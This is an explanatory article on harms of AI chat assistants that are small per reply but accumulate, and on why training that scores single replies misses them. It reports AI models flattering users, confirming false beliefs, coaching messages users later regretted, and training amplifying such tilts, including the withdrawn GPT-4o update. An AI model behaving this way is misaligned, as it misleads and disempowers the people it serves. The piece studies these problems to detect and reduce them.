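# Training AI systems against harms that are negligible individually but accumulate across interactions

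## Harms that add up and how chat models are trained

Some harms of AI chat assistants are negligible in any one reply and become serious only when the replies add up, either over months with one user or across millions of users. For example, an assistant might steadily over-validate a user, or give the same opinion to everyone who asks. Developers mostly train these assistants by scoring single replies, which makes such harms hard to train away.

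*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. The reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of what happened and breaks no content rule. Suppose the user has another quarrel the next week and asks again, and this continues for a year. By the end, the assistant may have validated the same account of other people dozens of times, learned which explanations this user accepts, and fitted its reassurance to them. A reviewer who saw only one of those replies would be right to pass it. The worry is that the replies together may make other explanations steadily harder for the user to consider, though they may instead help the user reflect. Li and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this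 way.

A *diffuse harm* is negligible in one interaction but becomes significant when added up over many interactions or many users. In the quarrel case, the harm adds up within one person's life. Harms can also add up across a very large number of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's developer conference in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

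### Three forms of diffuse harm

The simplest form is *additive*, where the total harm is the sum of small fixed amounts, one per interaction. Suppose an assistant ends its replies with an unnecessary paragraph that takes ten seconds to read. If each of those 1.2 billion people reads one such paragraph a week, together they lose 12 billion seconds, or about 380 years, every week. The ten seconds are invented, but with any additive harm, preventing one instance saves the same amount regardless of what happens in other conversations.

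A *frequency-dependent* harm comes from how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. Suppose couples ask whether they should rent or buy a home, in circumstances where a sensible adviser could argue for either. "Buy" is good advice for any one of them, but if the model tells nearly every such couple to buy, many people hear one side of an open question from one source, and they may all act on it in the same year.

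A harm is *history-dependent* when the effect of a reply depends on what the same user received before. Getting one algebra problem worked out the night before a deadline does a student very little harm. But if the student has had every problem worked out since the start of term, they have had no practice, and the next worked solution harms them more than the first one did. Li and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible. A request for personal information can be more persuasive once trust has grown, and details that a user gave for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. The order of replies also matters, since a later reply can correct an earlier mistake.

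The period over which warning signs appear also matters. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. Within one conversation, this may simply be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly sessions, it may point to a riskier pattern. The amount of text is much the same in both cases, and a model that cannot tell them apart may fail to respond properly to the second.

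These distinctions change what the right penalty is. For an additive harm, the main difficulty is measurement. Showing that the paragraph takes up ten seconds of a user's time may require a large trial because the effect is so small. Once the harm has been measured, the penalty can be set from it, and every reply with the paragraph gets the same deduction.

A fixed deduction doesn't work for renting and buying. Suppose an even split of advice does no harm. When the model says "buy" to half the couples, one more "buy" adds no harm, and a fixed deduction would only push the model towards "rent" until it said that to everyone. A deduction makes sense when the model says "buy" to 95% of them, but at 20% "buy" should get a bonus. The right penalty therefore depends on how often the model currently says "buy", and it changes as training changes the model.

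When a harm depends on the user's history, the same worked solution can deserve no penalty for one student and a large penalty for another. A scorer who sees only the solution cannot tell which penalty is right.

Real harms often combine these forms. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. Each flattering reply may reduce accuracy slightly, which is an additive harm. Li and colleagues also ask whether repeated agreement changes how a user seeks out other views. If it does, sycophancy is history-dependent too, and a fixed penalty per flattering reply would miss part of the harm.

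### Small and common, severe and rare

An average harm of one unit per conversation can describe two very different situations. Each of 10,000 conversations might do one unit of harm, or 9,999 might do none while the remaining one does 10,000 units, for example by encouraging a person in crisis towards self-harm. A developer who looked only at the average might dismiss either.

Rare disasters and small harms that accumulate need different methods. A disastrous conversation is probably easy for a reader to recognise but hard to find. If one conversation in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Developers therefore have to search for these cases, either by running automatic classifiers over very large logs or by building tests to provoke the failure. If the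 reply is recognisably bad, penalising it heavily is a reasonable remedy.

Small, common harms occur throughout the logs, but reading more transcripts does little to reveal them because each transcript looks fine. Comparing outcomes between many people who received the behaviour and many who did not can expose such a harm. Only small, common harms are diffuse in the sense defined above.

The line between thin and concentrated harms can blur in practice. Small effects that build up over months in one vulnerable person can end in severe harm, and Mitchell and colleagues cite case studies in which long interactions led users to act in ways that harmed their lives. Averaging over people who differ can also make a concentrated harm look like a thin one. Li and colleagues point to research on adolescents in which the association between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for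 some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. A single average would have hidden these differences. Breaking the results down by subgroup is the obvious remedy, although Li and colleagues warn that badly designed subgroup analysis also produces unreliable findings.

### Neighbouring terms, and a caution about repetition

Researchers have not yet agreed on a term for these harms. Li and colleagues use *accumulative AI risk* for risk that "develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback of user–AI interactions". Other researchers use *interaction harms* for gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated exchanges with an AI system, even where each response looks benign. Mitchell and colleagues describe *longitudinal effects*, which grow or only appear as the interaction continues. These terms centre on a user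 who keeps coming back, so they fit the history-dependent form best. Li and colleagues add that modest effects may matter when they extend across large populations, but the couples asking about houses do not fit any of the three definitions well, since each couple could ask once and never return.

Two cases from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for evaluating how AI affects people, illustrate what researchers classify as interaction harms. In the first, labeled as decision support becoming decision substitution, a simulated user asked a model named Terra to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer elsewhere with better prospects, more expensive housing and less contact with family and friends. Terra began acceptably, with a weighted comparison and questions about affordability, professional growth and whether the move was reversible. In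 the second, the simulated user asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did. The model appropriately distinguished AI responses from human understanding, but the researchers are concerned that such a disclaimer can appear alongside language that presents the assistant as the preferable source of emotional understanding. Because the users were simulated, the cases show what models write but cannot establish how it affects people.

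Li and colleagues also warn against *trajectory neglect*, the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use. It happens when assessors give priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Evaluators make this mistake when they sample a system's outputs, find none unacceptable, and conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. Collecting conversations of several turns does not fix the mistake if evaluators label only the final answer.

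It would be equally wrong to treat repetition itself as the harm, as Li and colleagues stress. People learn through repetition, good advice is supposed to change what someone believes or does, and studies of AI companions have reported momentary reductions in loneliness across a week of use. Daily use is not evidence of harm until someone specifies an adverse outcome and examines how it relates to use of the assistant. Even then, the cause can run the other way, because someone who is growing isolated for other reasons may turn to an assistant as a result. Counting return visits as harm would penalise an assistant that tutors patiently as well as one that flatters.

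### How preferences become probabilities

To train against a diffuse harm, a developer has to work with the existing methods for training chat models. The *prompt* is the text a model receives, and the *response* is the text it produces. A prompt usually includes the conversation so far as well as the latest question, and it may include notes from earlier sessions if the product has a memory feature. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible response y a probability, written π(y | x), and the system draws one response according to those probabilities. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities a *policy*. The probabilities matter for frequency-dependent harms because the share of couples advised to buy is the total probability that the policy gives to responses recommending it.

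Initial training on large amounts of text produces a policy that writes fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. To improve it, developers collect *preference comparisons*: a person, or another model standing in for one, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. Nobody can compare every response that the policy might ever write, so developers train a *reward model* to predict the choices. It gives each response a score r(x, y), and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

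P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 73%, and if A leads by 0.04 points, it is about 51%. A little flattery might give a response a lead of 0.04 points. No individual rater would notice such a slight preference, but it can still affect the next stage of training.

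That stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL). In repeated rounds, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the rest less probable. When the whole procedure starts from human comparisons, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

One widely used RL algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. If the policy writes four responses and they earn rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3, then the group's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the first two responses get an *advantage* of −1 and become less probable, while the other two get +1 and become more probable. In general:

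advantage of response i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

To keep the changes modest, the algorithm removes the incentive to shift a probability by more than a set fraction in one update. It also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

A penalty for a small harm affects training only if the responses in a group differ in how much of that harm they contain. If all four responses to the quarrel question contain the same undue reassurance and each loses 0.1 for it, the group mean also drops by 0.1, so every advantage stays the same and the penalty has no effect.

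Dividing by the standard deviation can also do the opposite and magnify a small difference. With rewards of 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, the advantages are again +1 and −1, so a harm that lowers the reward by 0.01 affects training as strongly as the two-point gap did before. Some researchers leave the division out, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The same four responses then get advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, which are two hundred times smaller. The effect of a tiny penalty can therefore depend on a detail of the algorithm that has nothing to do with harm.

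At every stage of the standard procedure, each score applies to a single response to a single prompt. Mitchell and colleagues object that existing RL techniques for language models account only for immediate human preferences and do not penalize the way those preferences may deteriorate over long periods. In the quarrel case, a rater would compare two replies to this week's question and could reasonably pick the warmer one.

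## Why judging one response at a time misses them

When a user describes their latest quarrel, a rater who picks the warmer reply may have judged that reply correctly. Judging one response at a time still misses diffuse harms, for four reasons: the harm can be smaller than the noise in the ratings, the evidence for it can lie outside the transcript, the harm can occur long after the rating, and some harms depend only on how often a model gives a particular answer.

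### A harm smaller than the noise

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two responses' scores into a preference rate. It assumes that each response has one underlying score and that a rater chooses between the two at random, with the higher-scoring response more likely to be chosen. Raters misread, get tired and disagree, and the model treats all of this as randomness in the choice. When the gap is small, the preference rate differs from 50% by about a quarter of the gap.

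Suppose two replies to the quarrel question are equally good, except that one contains a little undue reassurance that harms the user by 0.02 reward units. Even if raters weighed this harm perfectly, they would pick the reply without the reassurance only 50.5% of the time, or about 505 times in 1,000 comparisons. A fair coin flipped 1,000 times would usually land heads between 469 and 531 times.

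To detect the shift, a developer needs far more comparisons. The usual standard is 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists). This requires

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 78,000 comparisons

In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power, 0.25 is the variance of a single fifty-fifty choice, and 0.005 is the shift in the preference rate. Because the shift is squared, detecting a harm ten times as large takes only about 800 comparisons, while detecting one half as large takes more than 300,000. These figures assume that the two replies in each pair differ only in the reassurance, which is almost never true of real pairs.

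### How training enlarges a tilt that nobody noticed

Raters may also slightly prefer replies with the reassurance. Suppose it raises a reply's score by 0.02 instead of lowering it. A developer would need the same 78,000 comparisons to detect this preference. Reinforcement learning can act on it without those comparisons, because it uses the reward model's scores. If the reward model has learned the preference, it scores the reassuring reply 0.02 higher every time.

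Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. Let β be the strength of the pull towards reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The policy that strikes the best balance is

new π(y | x) ∝ old π(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

In other words, each response's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A lead of 0.02 therefore multiplies the odds of the reassuring reply by e^(0.02β). If the old policy gave the two replies equally often, then at β = 1 the new one gives the reassuring reply 50.5% of the time, which matches the raters' own preference rate. That share rises to 55% at β = 10, 73% at β = 50 and 88% at β = 100, even though the raters were almost indifferent. The share changes less if the old policy was already nearly certain. Starting from 1%, it reaches only about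 7% at β = 100.

Training also amplifies reward gaps that are not statistically significant. With 10,000 relevant comparisons, chance could easily leave the reward model with a gap anywhere from −0.02 to +0.06. At β = 100, the trained model would reassure 12% of the time with a gap of −0.02 and nearly always with a gap of +0.06.

Checking average scores is not a reliable safeguard. Suppose half of the old policy's replies flatter the user, and the plain replies all score 0. Nine in ten of the flattering replies are mild and score 0.08, while one in ten is so excessive that raters dislike it and scores −0.85. The flattering replies then average −0.013, so a developer would conclude that the reward model slightly penalizes flattery. Yet at β = 10, training raises the share of flattering replies from a half to two-thirds. It removes the excessive replies and increases the share of mild ones,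 which someone reviewing one transcript at a time would approve.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis behind these figures assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, which real training lacks. They also tested the mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

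They then applied *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward without any further training. Sycophancy rose with N where the scores had favoured agreement and fell where they had favoured correction. This supports the claim that the tilt sets the direction of the change, but it does not show that a tilt as small as 0.02 would have a visible effect in a real system.

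Reward models in use have biases that are much easier to measure. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five open reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. To test for sycophancy, they kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. An unbiased model would still score the correct answer highest. The best of the five switched to the wrong answer about 24% of the time, and the worst two did so 58% and 63% of the time. The 63% model, an older one, also chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, so some of its switching may be due to general unreliability rather than sycophancy.

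All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it included an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chat model on these scores would reward it for sounding surer than it should. That is a plausible diffuse harm, since one overconfident sentence rarely matters much.

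Fein and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by removing the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to each bias. This reduced biases about length, uncertainty and an answer's position in a list. For sycophancy, reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or involved other trade-offs. Attempts to remove a bias can also overshoot. Several newer reward models that were trained not to favour long answers now penalize long correct answers, and sometimes prefer a shorter wrong one. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with checkable answers and did not train chat models on the reward models' scores, so their results do not show how much of each bias reaches users.

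### Evidence outside the transcript

A developer can overcome noise with enough comparisons, but more comparisons do not help if the transcript lacks the facts that would reveal the harm, such as whether the student with the algebra problem had practised at all that term.

The same problem affects advice about other people. In the quarrel case, a rater reads one person's account of an argument and cannot know whether it is fair. If the assistant drafts an angry message, the rater cannot see whether the user sent it or how the friend responded. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that companies rarely find out whether a conversation changed a user's behaviour, improved their knowledge or helped with the original problem. They argue that single-session tests therefore give too little weight to regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance.

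A safeguard can find some of the missing evidence only by examining the user's other conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, acknowledges that its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. Other evidence never enters a transcript, for example when a user regrets a message but tells only a sister.

### Approval now, costs later

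Even users who eventually learn what harm a reply did have usually rated it before then. The person in the quarrel case feels better immediately on reading the reassurance. If it contributes to their losing a friend, that happens months later, when nobody is asking them for a rating.

Anderson and colleagues describe this as a *credit-assignment problem*: when an outcome arrives late, it is hard to work out which earlier actions contributed to it. Suppose a user who has received 500 replies over six months reports feeling more isolated. The developer has only this late and noisy report to work out which replies contributed, and much of the isolation may have nothing to do with any of them. Ratings of individual replies are easy to collect and available at once, so training tends to rely on them. Anderson and colleagues add that commercial incentives encourage this too, since companies often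 measure success by whether users are satisfied and come back.

Users' own ratings provide some of the best evidence on the gap between approval and later harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 563,612 Claude interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, of which 79.8% received a thumbs-up. A classifier assessed each interaction's *disempowerment potential*, meaning its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In all three categories, interactions with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

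The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval fell well below the baseline for value judgements and actions but stayed above it for beliefs. This is consistent with people approving of a reply until they see its effects, since a person who has come to believe something false may never find out. But the drop is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, the signs of distorted judgements and actions often included expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

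The higher approval also has other possible explanations. Users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Timing may account for part of the gap. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Flagged interactions therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, but that does not rule out a timing effect.

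Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses would correct for users' short-term approval. From 3,600 synthetic conversations, they selected 360 that were especially likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and another Claude model judged which ones supported disempowerment. The researchers applied best-of-N selection using the reward model.

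Selecting more strongly for reward did not substantially change the share of disempowering responses. The reward model did not show the strong preference for these responses that the raw thumbs data seemed to suggest, but it did not reliably protect against them either. The conversations were artificial and the judge sometimes classified near-identical responses differently, so this is evidence about one reward model under a deliberately difficult test.

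The individual examples can be hard to judge. In one, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old having a tantrum because the television is off. Both replies advise holding firm. The reply phrased as a set of instructions scored 1.246, while the one that also told the parent that they knew their own child best scored 0.559. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer the instructions about two-thirds of the time. That preference may not be wrong, since a parent dealing with a tantrum may reasonably want to be told what to do.

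Sharma and colleagues suggest that the approval might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and under their definition, deference is not disempowering in itself. If people would still endorse the choice to defer months later, their thumbs-up was accurate and a penalty would override what they want, but if they would come to regret it, the thumbs-up was misleading. A rating collected at the end of the conversation is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires asking again later or using hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

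### One reply has no frequency

A rater can miss a frequency-dependent harm even with perfect foresight and complete knowledge of the user. The rater could spend ten years following one of the couples who asked whether to rent or buy, and nothing about that couple would show how many others had received the same advice.

The right deduction for "buy" depends on both β and the model's current share of such advice. By the formula from Shapira and colleagues, if the old policy outputs "buy" for 80% of couples and β is 10, then "buy" must score 0.14 less than "rent" to bring the share down to 50%. A rater who reads a single "buy" reply has no reason to deduct 0.14, because nothing is wrong with that reply.

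Unlike the noise problem, this one can be easy to detect by looking at several replies together. If a model says "buy" 95% of the time, five replies to the same question will all recommend buying 77% of the time. If it said "buy" half the time, that would happen only 3% of the time. But in standard training, raters never judge the mix across several replies. Anderson and colleagues similarly complain that commercial systems optimize for each user's satisfaction and leave effects on the population to audits after the fact.

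Even an audit can miss a harm if it counts the wrong thing. Shapira and colleagues note that a bias towards agreement can favour opposite sides of an issue, depending on what each user believes. If half of the users hold one view and half the other, a tally of the model's opinions could be evenly split even though every user hears their own view repeated back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

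An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how several of these blind spots can combine. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and later withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response, and their relative weights shape the final behaviour. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had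 been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift, and that in some cases a user's stored memories made the effects worse.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that shares it. ChatGPT users rate responses to their own prompts when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, so these ratings might be especially risky. Nobody has yet shown that this caused the April problem. OpenAI presented its own explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison in which it removed one change at a time.

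OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy specifically. It released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

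By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI probably discovered the problem quickly because the change was large. If the update had increased ChatGPT's flattery by only a twentieth as much, the same evaluations would have passed it, and users might never have noticed.

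OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of the company's two accounts, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Most of the remedies in the two accounts concern testing and release. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to steer models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to give users more control over the assistant's personality.

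OpenAI's promise most relevant to diffuse harms is to revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Neither account explains how the company would measure that satisfaction or trace it to particular replies.

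## Finding diffuse harms in deployment logs

Raters see one conversation at a time. A pattern too faint to notice in any single conversation may still show up in a count across the millions in a developer's logs. Nobody could read that many conversations, and users did not expect strangers to read them. Developers can instead have language models read the logs and report only totals and summaries.

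### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works in five steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked the assistant to do. Each answer is a *facet*. Software fills in simple facets, such as the number of turns, by counting.
2. An embedding model converts one of the written facets into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters whose numbers lie close together.
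3. A language model looks at sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, into broad categories with narrower ones inside them.
5. An analyst browses the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The language model leaves out private details when it describes a conversation, and again when it summarizes a cluster. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. However, the layers are heuristic, as *Urania* (2025) notes, and give no mathematical guarantee. *Urania*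 explores a version with *differential privacy*, which strictly limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from such summaries.

To test accuracy, the Clio team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

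Clio can expose patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were abusing the service in a coordinated way, and removed them.

If a facet recorded whether the assistant recommended renting or buying, the same method could measure the share of "buy" answers with a simple count. Undue reassurance is harder to find, because a facet that records only the topic groups the conversation about a quarrel with other requests for relationship advice, whether or not the reply was too reassuring. Someone has to decide what to look for and write a question that a model can answer from the transcript.

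### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues wrote such questions for disempowerment potential. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025, and processed them in four stages.

In the first stage, a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

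A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential to distort beliefs (*reality distortion*), value judgements and actions. On the reality distortion scale, failing to correct a minor factual error is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. The other four scales covered *amplifying factors*, which may make harm more likely but are not harms themselves. These were the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

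In the third stage, Opus 4.5 summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation. In the fourth, the researchers clustered these summaries using Clio's method, so that they could study common patterns without reading anyone's transcript.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Anthropic puts the severe rates for value judgements and actions at about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300, but it describes the user's situation, and a person in crisis may still get good help.

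The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, although Anthropic's description of its chart puts the figure at about 9.5%. Society and culture and healthcare and wellness followed, at roughly 5% each. Software development made up about 40% of all use and had a rate below 1%. An average over all traffic would therefore hide the higher rates in other subjects, and could fall simply because more programmers signed up.

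For diffuse harms, the mild ratings may matter more than the severe ones. An assistant that repeatedly lets small errors pass would get many "mild" ratings and perhaps no "severe" ones. Anthropic reported mild potential for harm in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the rating scale. For reality distortion, mild cases were about 20 times as common as severe ones. The study focused on moderate and severe cases, which are easier to justify as worrying but include more of the concentrated harm that a reader could recognise in a single transcript.

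### Signs of harm within a conversation

Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had drafted. Sharma and colleagues call this *actualized* distortion. They found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, but no cases for value judgements. In the action cases, users had typically sent a partner, relative or romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Some then came back to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

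These figures probably understate how often distortion happens, because they count only cases that the user mentions in the same conversation. Most users in the reality distortion cases expressed no regret and still held the belief when the conversation ended.

The researchers also had Opus 4.5 classify how the behaviour in each cluster developed over a conversation. Potential reality distortion usually escalated. A user might voice a suspicion, have it confirmed, and then raise a larger one based on that confirmation. This resembles a history-dependent harm, but within a single transcript. Value judgement and action distortion were mostly stable, with users asking for a verdict or a script for one decision after another. However, a substantial number of action distortion cases also escalated.

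The evidence of escalation is suggestive but indirect. The model coded cluster summaries, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge were not always faithful to the transcripts. Selection could also exaggerate the pattern, since a conversation that escalates is more likely to reach the moderate level and so enter the analysis.

### How well the ratings were checked

The researchers tested the screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It missed 12.07% of those that the full classifier labeled moderate or severe on at least one scale. It missed a larger share of mild cases, which matter most for diffuse harms.

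This test has two problems. It compared the screen with Opus 4.5 rather than with people, so it could not reveal a harm that both models miss. The test conversations also differed from ordinary traffic. The screen kept 21.6% of them but only 7.35% of the December sample, and its miss rate may also be different on ordinary traffic.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the person's rating in 96.29% of cases. This is a weak standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it whenever the person chose none, mild or moderate. On ordinary traffic, that classifier would score over 99.9% for reality distortion. It would have scored lower on these 50 conversations, which included extra cases that looked severe. But if the person's ratings had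 been spread evenly over the four levels, always answering "mild" would still have scored 75%, and random guessing 62.5%.

The exact-match rate of 74.29% is more informative. The classifier and the person disagreed on 90 of the 350 ratings, by one level in 77 cases and by more in 13. One-level errors can change the results a lot because each level is much rarer than the one below it. About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate reality distortion potential. If the classifier wrongly rated a tenth of these as severe, the severe count would rise by about half.

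Only one person did the labelling, so we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed. Reasonable people may differ on some of the 90 disagreements, in which case the classifier may be better than it looks.

A developer can look for systematic errors by comparing two classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find clusters where Anthropic's safety classifiers disagreed with a separate model's ratings. The safety classifiers had been wrongly flagging résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

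### Correcting a count for classifier error

When a harm is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.076% of conversations have a severe problem, and a classifier catches 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (its *false-positive rate*). In a million conversations, the classifier flags 684 of the 760 real cases and about 999 of the 999,240 harmless conversations. Only 684 of its 1,683 flags, or about 41%, are correct, and it flags 0.168% of all conversations, more than twice the share that have a severe problem.

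If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong. The flag rate is the sum of the correct and false flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.076%. This estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the developer believed that rate to be 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would fall to 0.02%. Telling these two rates apart would take many thousands of hand-labelled conversations.

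The 50 conversations that the human labelled are far too few to measure the classifier's false-positive rate. That rate can be at most about 0.076%, because the classifier rated only 0.076% of the December conversations as severe for reality distortion. But even a false-positive rate of 0.04% would make more than half of those flags wrong.

The same problem weakens the evidence on actualized distortion. Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of positive examples to check those classifiers against. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in a large dataset. But a false-positive rate of 0.01% would account for more than half of the 0.018% of conversations flagged for actualized action distortion. Their 95% confidence interval of 0.016% to 0.021% covers only random variation in which conversations were sampled, not classifier errors.

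Checking the flags directly often takes less work. By having people review about 400 randomly chosen flags, the developer could estimate the share that are correct (the *precision*) to within about five percentage points. The true prevalence is then the flag rate multiplied by the precision and divided by the sensitivity. Estimating the sensitivity still requires searching for missed cases, and people can review transcripts only if users have agreed to share them or the developer's privacy rules allow it.

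### How many conversations it takes to see a change

A developer will often care less about the exact prevalence than about whether a new model has raised it. To compare two periods at the usual standard of 5% significance and 80% power, the number of conversations needed in each is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. As an illustration, suppose that a severe problem becomes 10% more common, rising from 0.076% to 0.0836% of conversations. Detecting the rise takes about 2.2 million conversations per period, more than the whole December sample. If the prevalence doubled, about 31,000 would be enough.

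These figures assume a perfect classifier. With the classifier from the earlier illustration, false flags add noise and missed cases shrink the measured increase, so detecting the same 10% increase takes about 5.8 million conversations per period. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so the developer needs even more conversations if a few heavy users produce many of the flags.

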